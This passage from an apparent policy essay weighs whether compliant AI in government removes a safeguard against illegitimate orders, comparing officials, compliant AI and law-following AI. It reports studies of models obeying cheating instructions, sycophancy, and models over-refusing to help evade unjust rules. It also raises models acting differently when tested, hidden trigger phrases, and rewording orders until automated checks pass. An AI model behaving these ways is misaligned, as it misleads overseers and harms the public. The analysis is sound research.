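Officials will make mistakes even with good tests, and a simple calculation shows when those mistakes outweigh the benefits. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2 percent of a leader's orders are illegitimate, and that officials block half of these but also 10 percent of the legitimate ones. Blocking a legitimate order costs 1 unit, and an illegitimate order that takes effect does harm *H*. Averaged over all orders:

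harm prevented = 0.02 × 0.5 × *H* = 0.01 × *H*

cost of wrongly blocked orders = 0.98 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.098

| Harm of an illegitimate order | Harm prevented per order | Cost per order | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.098 | +0.902 |
| 9.8 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.098 | −0.048 |

Resistance does much more good than harm if illegitimate orders are disastrous, but more harm than good if they are only moderately harmful. In every row, about 91 percent of the orders that officials block are legitimate. An appointee could therefore be right that most resistance is unjustified, and a defender of resistance could also be right that the country is better off with it.

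Suppose stricter tests cut wrongful blocking from 10 percent to 1 percent, but also make officials so timid that they stop only a quarter of illegitimate orders. When the harm is 5, resistance now does slightly more good than damage (0.025 against 0.0098). When the harm is 100, resistance prevents only half as much harm as before. This supports strict tests for ordinary disputes and more latitude when an order threatens catastrophe.

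The share of illegitimate orders matters just as much. If it rose from 2 percent to 20 percent, the original, careless pattern of resistance would be worthwhile even at a harm of 5, because it would prevent 0.5 units of harm and cause 0.08. People who agree about the tests may therefore still disagree about resistance because they disagree about how lawless the leader is.

The calculation leaves out how leaders respond. A leader who expects refusals may drop a bad order before giving it, or may replace the staff first. Nou accepts that open disobedience will provoke a backlash from the president and probably harm administration for some time afterwards. Both could hurt officials who never resisted anything and the people who depend on their work.

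## Whether compliant AI would remove a safeguard or an undemocratic veto

A leader who expects refusals can replace staff with more loyal people or with compliant AI, meaning a system that carries out any order from its government user, lawful or not. If agencies came to rely on such systems, officials would handle far fewer orders and so have far fewer chances to resist. Whether voters should welcome that depends on how officials have used those chances.

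Federal agencies have not gone that far. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development across the government, including tools for assessing disaster damage and spotting fraudulent medical bills (*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Federal uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, grew ninefold in one year (*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein, 2025). In April 2026, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced a plan to automate a million work hours a year, equal to roughly 500 full-time jobs. The agency had cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024 (*Ready or Not AI Government Is Already Here*, Independent Media Institute, 2026).

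These figures count tools and hours, so they don't show how many decisions officials have handed over. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, May 2026) said that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works but would come for the federal workforce "sooner or later".

### The safeguard argument

People who fear compliant AI argue roughly as follows:

1. A leader needs many people to cooperate in order to abuse public power on a large scale.
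2. Some of those people will refuse, or will tell the public.
3. Compliant AI would do neither.
4. Replacing officials with compliant AI would therefore remove a safeguard against abuse.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks the real limits on presidents have always been practical rather than constitutional. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Rozenshtein imagines requiring every government memo to pass through an AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts. One person could then control nearly three million employees. He asks supporters of unitary executive theory whether the friction they dislike is "a feature, not a bug".

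According to O'Keefe and colleagues, officials sometimes refuse orders because the law protects those who will not break it, because a later president's Justice Department may prosecute those who do, and because they have moral commitments of their own. None of this would affect an AI system unless someone designed it to. Abuses would also be less likely to come to light. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because individuals spoke up, whereas a government would design its AI to keep secrets and could give it the most controversial work for that reason.

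The speed of automation makes the problem worse. Under Order D, where the law forbids the benefits cut, a human office might need weeks to stop everyone's payments, while an automated one could finish overnight, before any judge could intervene, and leave the recipients to sue for the money.

People harmed by a compliant AI might have nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can seek damages from a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but the statute applies only to a "person". If an AI system running the prison did the same thing in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner might get no compensation.

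The second premise is the weakest. Most officials carry out most orders, Milgram's participants went further than anyone had predicted, and Australian officials with secure jobs failed to stop Robodebt. But the argument doesn't depend on refusal being common. One official's report about Ukraine led to an impeachment, and such a report becomes less likely as a leader needs fewer people. The people who configure and run the AI could still refuse, but a leader can check the loyalty of fifty engineers much more easily than that of fifty thousand officials.

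### The veto argument

The opposing argument starts from the same friction:

1. Voters choose leaders, and statutes leave those leaders many lawful choices.
2. Officials' delay and reluctance block some of those choices.
3. Voters cannot remove the officials responsible.
4. Compliant AI would carry out the leader's choices promptly and as ordered.
5. Losing the friction would therefore be a gain for democracy.

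The Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state* concedes that the United States has no deep state in the original Turkish sense, but recommends AI to remedy something milder. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that helping presidents carry out their policies has significant benefits. Rozenshtein makes the case for compliant AI most forcefully, although he rejects it. If the president is the only official the whole nation elects, a system that aligned every decision with the president's preferences would be "the apogee of democratic accountability".

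The argument works well for Order A, the lawful but unwise cut. It also works for the regulation that Labor Department staff reportedly wanted a year to draft. An AI system could produce a draft the same day, and the appointee could compare it with the staff's version.

It works less well when the leader has not decided anything. Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. An AI system could infer a presidential "opinion" on everything else, such as wetlands permits or organic food labels. Neither the voters nor the president would have chosen those policies. An official who guesses what the president wants has the same problem, but one official's wrong guess does not spread to every agency at once.

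Removing officials' discretion can also take power from the legislature. Congress has set harsh penalties for many offences on the understanding that prosecutors would pursue the serious cases and mostly ignore the rest. If AI detected and punished every violation, enforcement would be much harsher than Congress intended, even though each penalty was lawful.

The biggest problem with the veto argument is that it justifies obedience only to lawful choices, whereas compliant AI obeys every order. Such an AI would stop officials from stalling Order A, but it would also carry out Order D, which is unlawful. Anyone who wants only the first result should want a system that can refuse unlawful orders.

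### Whether AI would serve the leader at all

Both arguments assume that an AI system would do what the leader wants. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, doubts this, citing the history of imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he could hold all executive power. No emperor could answer all the paperwork, so secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document. Approving a suggestion was much easier than working out a new answer, so the secretaries increasingly made the decisions, even though the emperors kept the right to decide.

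Earlier, the Tang emperors had used palace eunuchs to carry urgent messages past a slow bureaucracy. The eunuchs gained power by choosing which reports the emperor saw first. An AI system that finds documents, ranks them and drafts a reply combines both roles. Niu adds that developers train these systems partly on human approval, which can teach them to agree with users who are wrong.

The statistical evidence for this is thin. Niu compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures than one would otherwise expect. Niu attributes this to such governments absorbing failures internally, where voters can't see them. These governments may also make fewer mistakes, and Niu presents the comparison only as a plausibility test.

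The problem could also affect the president directly. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, expects presidents to acquire their own AI adviser, which would draw on classified and public information. He warns that flattery from such a system could create an echo chamber at the top of government. He also asks whether a president who defers to it has given up a duty that the Constitution assigns to the president alone. In one survey he cites, 44 percent of senior executives said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned.

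Power may also pass to whoever sells or sets up the system. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, argue that when an agency buys a general-purpose AI system, much of the agency's policy then depends on the contract and the settings. Purchasing is subject to few of the public comment requirements that apply to formal rules. They also note that Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that federal agencies already use. One company's decision could therefore disrupt many parts of the government.

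*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that advanced AI could give the state despotic powers of surveillance and control, or leave it too weak against private groups with powerful AI of their own.

Human officials filter information too, as the EPA lawyers did if they really kept major cases from the political appointees they worked for. But a leader can question those lawyers, compare their accounts and reassign them. A leader would find it harder to notice which documents a search system left out. Automation might therefore move the unelected veto to a contractor or the team that configures the system, where voters would find it harder to see.

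### How AI systems respond to improper requests

If the safeguard argument is right, machines will obey bad instructions more often than people do. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this as part of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 and summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In one task, people earned more by reporting a higher die roll. In another, they could pay less tax by under-reporting their income. Some participants wrote instructions, and other people or an AI model then carried them out.

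| Task | People who obeyed an instruction to cheat fully | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

The pattern held for several other models. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a line in the user's own instructions that expressly prohibited cheating in that task, which is little help against a leader who wants the model to cheat.

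People were also less honest when they could delegate to a machine. About 95 percent reported honestly when they did the die-roll task themselves, but no more than 16 percent did when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. So compliant AI might tempt leaders to give more bad orders, as well as carry out more of them.

These experiments used models that are now old, and the stakes were small. The human agents were strangers earning a bonus, with no oath, profession or colleagues. The results support the comparison between people and machines, but they don't show how often either would obey an unlawful order from a government.

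*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer models, 12 American and 12 Chinese, on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's and 23.6 percent of requests to take it from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate was 13.8 percent when one individual would lose it and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. Models also refused more often when the user claimed to be another AI agent, which could matter in an automated agency, where one system would often take its instructions from another.

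The refusal rates show that current models do not always comply, but they are a poor measure of how well refusals would work as a safeguard. Each test was a single message, so nobody pressed a model after it refused. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning, and a preliminary check of eight models found that reasoning lowered refusal rates on average. The requests involved no illegal methods, and refusing to help someone take power lawfully may be no better than an official's veto, since every election challenger wants to take power from the incumbent.

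Models can also be too deferential to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to generate 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. Most of the rules were defective, meaning that they were clearly unjust, unfairly applied, imposed without authority or subject to justified exceptions. The rest were sound. In one case, a journalist wanted to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The 18 model versions tested refused 75.4 percent of requests to evade defective rules. They refused somewhat less often, about two-thirds of the time, when the authority was illegitimate.

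The models often recognised that a rule was defective but still refused to help users evade it. Grok 4, which refused less, helped with 58 percent of requests to evade defective rules, but also with a third of requests to evade sound ones. The cases were synthetic and deliberately obvious, and the users were people subject to a rule rather than officials enforcing one. Still, a system that tends to refuse such requests might refuse to help a leader break a rule, and then refuse to help citizens evade it once the leader had changed it.

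All of these results could change, because developers choose how their models behave. Rozenshtein reports that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta could not have refused to supply it. A government that runs such a model itself can also retrain it to refuse less.

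### Law-following AI and the four test orders

Law-following AI is designed to obey its user only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues, who developed the idea, contrast it with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected penalty. A law-following system would refuse to break the law even if nobody could ever find out.

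Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so they could apply a large body of law and keep up with changes. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. Those duties would cover at least constitutional and criminal law, but perhaps not every minor regulation.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress let an agency spend money on AI agents only after the agency proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The requirement would cover the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but perhaps not designing leaflets for national parks.

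The four orders to stop benefit payments show how the systems differ:

| Order | Human official | Compliant AI | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lawful but unwise | Carries it out or resigns | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| B: lawful but gravely unjust | Carries it out, resigns or openly declines to take part | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| C: disputed legality | Presses for an answer, then complies unless it is clearly unlawful | Carries it out | Depends on who settles the law |
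| D: clearly forbidden | Refuses | Carries it out | Refuses |

(The column for human officials shows what they should do, not what they usually do.)

Law-following AI would address the main concern behind each argument, since it removes the veto over Order A and keeps the refusal of Order D. It would not stop Order B. Losing an official's refusal there is a limited loss, because a leader can usually replace an official who refuses, but voters would also lose the warning that a resignation gives. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour. They rely on it mainly because elected institutions make it and courts interpret it, which gives it an authority that a developer's values lack.

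Such a system is also hard to build. A model may follow the law when it detects a test and behave differently at other times, or someone may have secretly designed it to drop its restrictions when it receives a certain phrase. A safeguard that failed in either way would be worse than none if courts and legislators had come to trust it.

### Who would settle disputed law

Under Order C, lawyers disagree about whether there is "good cause" to end payments. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways for a system to handle such a dispute:

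- It could use its own judgment. But it might reach an eccentric conclusion, and would then apply it to every case at once.
- It could predict how a court would rule. That defers to a human institution, but many laws that bind the executive never come before a judge. The prediction would also have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.
- It could follow the president's interpretation. The president already has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and Congress may not be able to override that authority.
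- It could follow rulings by a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A single judge would then not be able to change the behaviour of every government system.

The third option would largely defeat the purpose of law-following AI, because a system that had to accept any opinion from the president's lawyers would differ little from compliant AI. A leader could have Order D treated as lawful by obtaining such an opinion, as officials did for interrogation techniques in 2002.

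Predicting court rulings seems the best starting point, but someone must decide how certain the system has to be before it refuses an order. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that a court would find no good cause. It would keep paying if it refuses every order that is more likely unlawful than not, but stop if it refuses only orders that are almost certainly unlawful. The second threshold is closer to the rule that Mr Justice Chamberlain set out for British officials, and it leaves arguable questions to the leader. But British officials take time to carry out an order, which gives people time to go to court. An automated agency would need a fixed delay to give them the same chance.

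Leaders could also learn to get around the system. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, builds a mathematical model of a government that inherits automated legal checks from its predecessor. To be useful, the checks must give stable answers and record their reasons. That makes blatant violations easy to detect, but it also lets insiders submit slightly different versions of an order until one passes. A leader who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents could then have a few people search for wording that passes, instead of having to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively.

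This result is theoretical, and people can also learn human lawyers' habits. It suggests limiting who may submit an order repeatedly and recording every attempt, so that an inspector could see, for example, that an order was approved on the fortieth try. Even with these measures, a system that follows the law has no reason to object to an order that uses a loophole.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

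A company that limits what its AI may do for a government raises the same question of legitimacy as an official who refuses an order. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

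In February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed:

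- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, as O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, recounts.
- In August a federal judge in California found that designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon may therefore keep its restrictions, and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

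In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon makes a version of the usurpation argument. It holds that an unelected supplier should not be able to forbid uses of AI in war or surveillance that Congress permits. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed.

Anthropic can reply that it is not an official. A company exercises no public power when it declines to sell something, and the government can buy from a competitor. Anthropic also stated its limits openly. Under the test for Order B, it may refuse to take part in a lawful use it considers gravely wrong, as long as it does not stop others from doing the work.

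I think that reply is right about the refusal itself, but it would not excuse secretly changing a system the government had already bought, which would be sabotage. The court found it reasonable to fear such sabotage and did not need to find that Anthropic had committed it. The reply also weakens as the government becomes more dependent on one supplier. If agencies can't replace Claude within a reasonable time, Anthropic's refusal works as a veto whatever the company intends. Goodwin and Salem sensibly conclude that Congress should decide whether the military may use AI in these ways, rather than leaving the outcome to either side's resolve.

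Anthropic has also tried to make the model itself refuse some requests. Martorell and colleagues note that developers including Anthropic say their models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic says this in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. Its reasoning closely follows the safeguard argument. Illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request.

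Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests judging legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable, for example to courts and voters, and acts openly. These tests are reasonable and would not lead a model to block an ordinary benefits cut. But Anthropic is a private company, and it can rewrite the tests it wrote. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a government could ask for a version with different rules.

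### Approval by Congress

If the design of an AI system determines which orders it will refuse, elected legislators could take part in approving the design. O'Keefe starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators don't vote on every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited damage, but a single AI system might do the work of a whole department. The proposal has four steps:

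1. Congress lists high-risk uses, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. It prohibits AI in those areas by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow tools.
2. The president submits a detailed plan for a particular system, covering its safeguards, test results, permitted users and permitted changes.
3. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary bill to allow that system.
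4. Congress monitors the system afterwards. Employees or suppliers who knowingly break the prohibition face civil and criminal penalties.

Because each approval is a statute, the scheme avoids the defect that the Supreme Court found in *INS v. Chadha*, where one house of Congress could act alone. Deadlock would also no longer favor the president, who can now usually adopt a system unless Congress passes a law against it. Under the proposal, the president could not use AI in these areas until Congress agreed. Legislators could also examine matters that are hard to define in a statute, such as how a system behaves when the law is unclear.

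One objection is that Congress is too divided and knows too little about AI. O'Keefe accepts much of this and proposes a new research office for Congress, with separate staff for each party. A harder problem is that the president could veto the original prohibition. The list of high-risk uses would also probably leave out a benefits agency, so its staff and recipients would have to rely on the general rules for government AI.

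The proposal answers the main complaint in the veto argument. If Congress approves a system that refuses certain orders, elected representatives have decided that it should refuse them, and a later Congress can change that decision.

### Error costs when nobody refuses

The earlier calculation of error costs can show how much depends on the kind of government that adopts the AI. In that example 2 percent of orders were illegitimate. Officials' wrongful blocking cost 0.098 units per order, and their justified blocking prevented 0.01 × *H*, where *H* is the harm of an illegitimate order that takes effect. Compliant AI blocks nothing, so:

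change from using compliant AI = 0.098 saved − 0.01 × *H* in harm no longer prevented

Suppose a law-following AI stops only the clearly unlawful orders, which make up 40 percent of the illegitimate ones, and wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate orders. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the total harm per order, counting both illegitimate orders that take effect and legitimate orders that don't.

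| Harm of an illegitimate order | Officials | Compliant AI | Law-following AI | Change from officials to compliant AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.098 | 2.000 | 1.210 | Net loss of 0.902 |
| 9.8 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.127 | None |
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.070 | Net gain of 0.048 |

Each side can therefore be right about a different government. In the high-harm case, compliant AI nearly doubles the total loss. Law-following AI does better than compliant AI in every row, but in the worst case it does slightly worse than officials because it carries out orders like B that are unjust but not clearly unlawful.

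Officials make their mistakes separately, so if one office misreads a statute, another may get it right. A single AI system could make the same mistake in every office on the same day, and the averages don't show this difference.

The gain in the low-harm case also depends on leaders giving the same orders whether or not anyone might refuse. If the share of illegitimate orders rose from 2 percent to 3 percent once refusals stopped, the harm from compliant AI would rise from 0.100 to 0.150, and the gain would disappear. Participants cheated far more when they could set a goal for a machine, which suggests that a rise of that size is quite possible.
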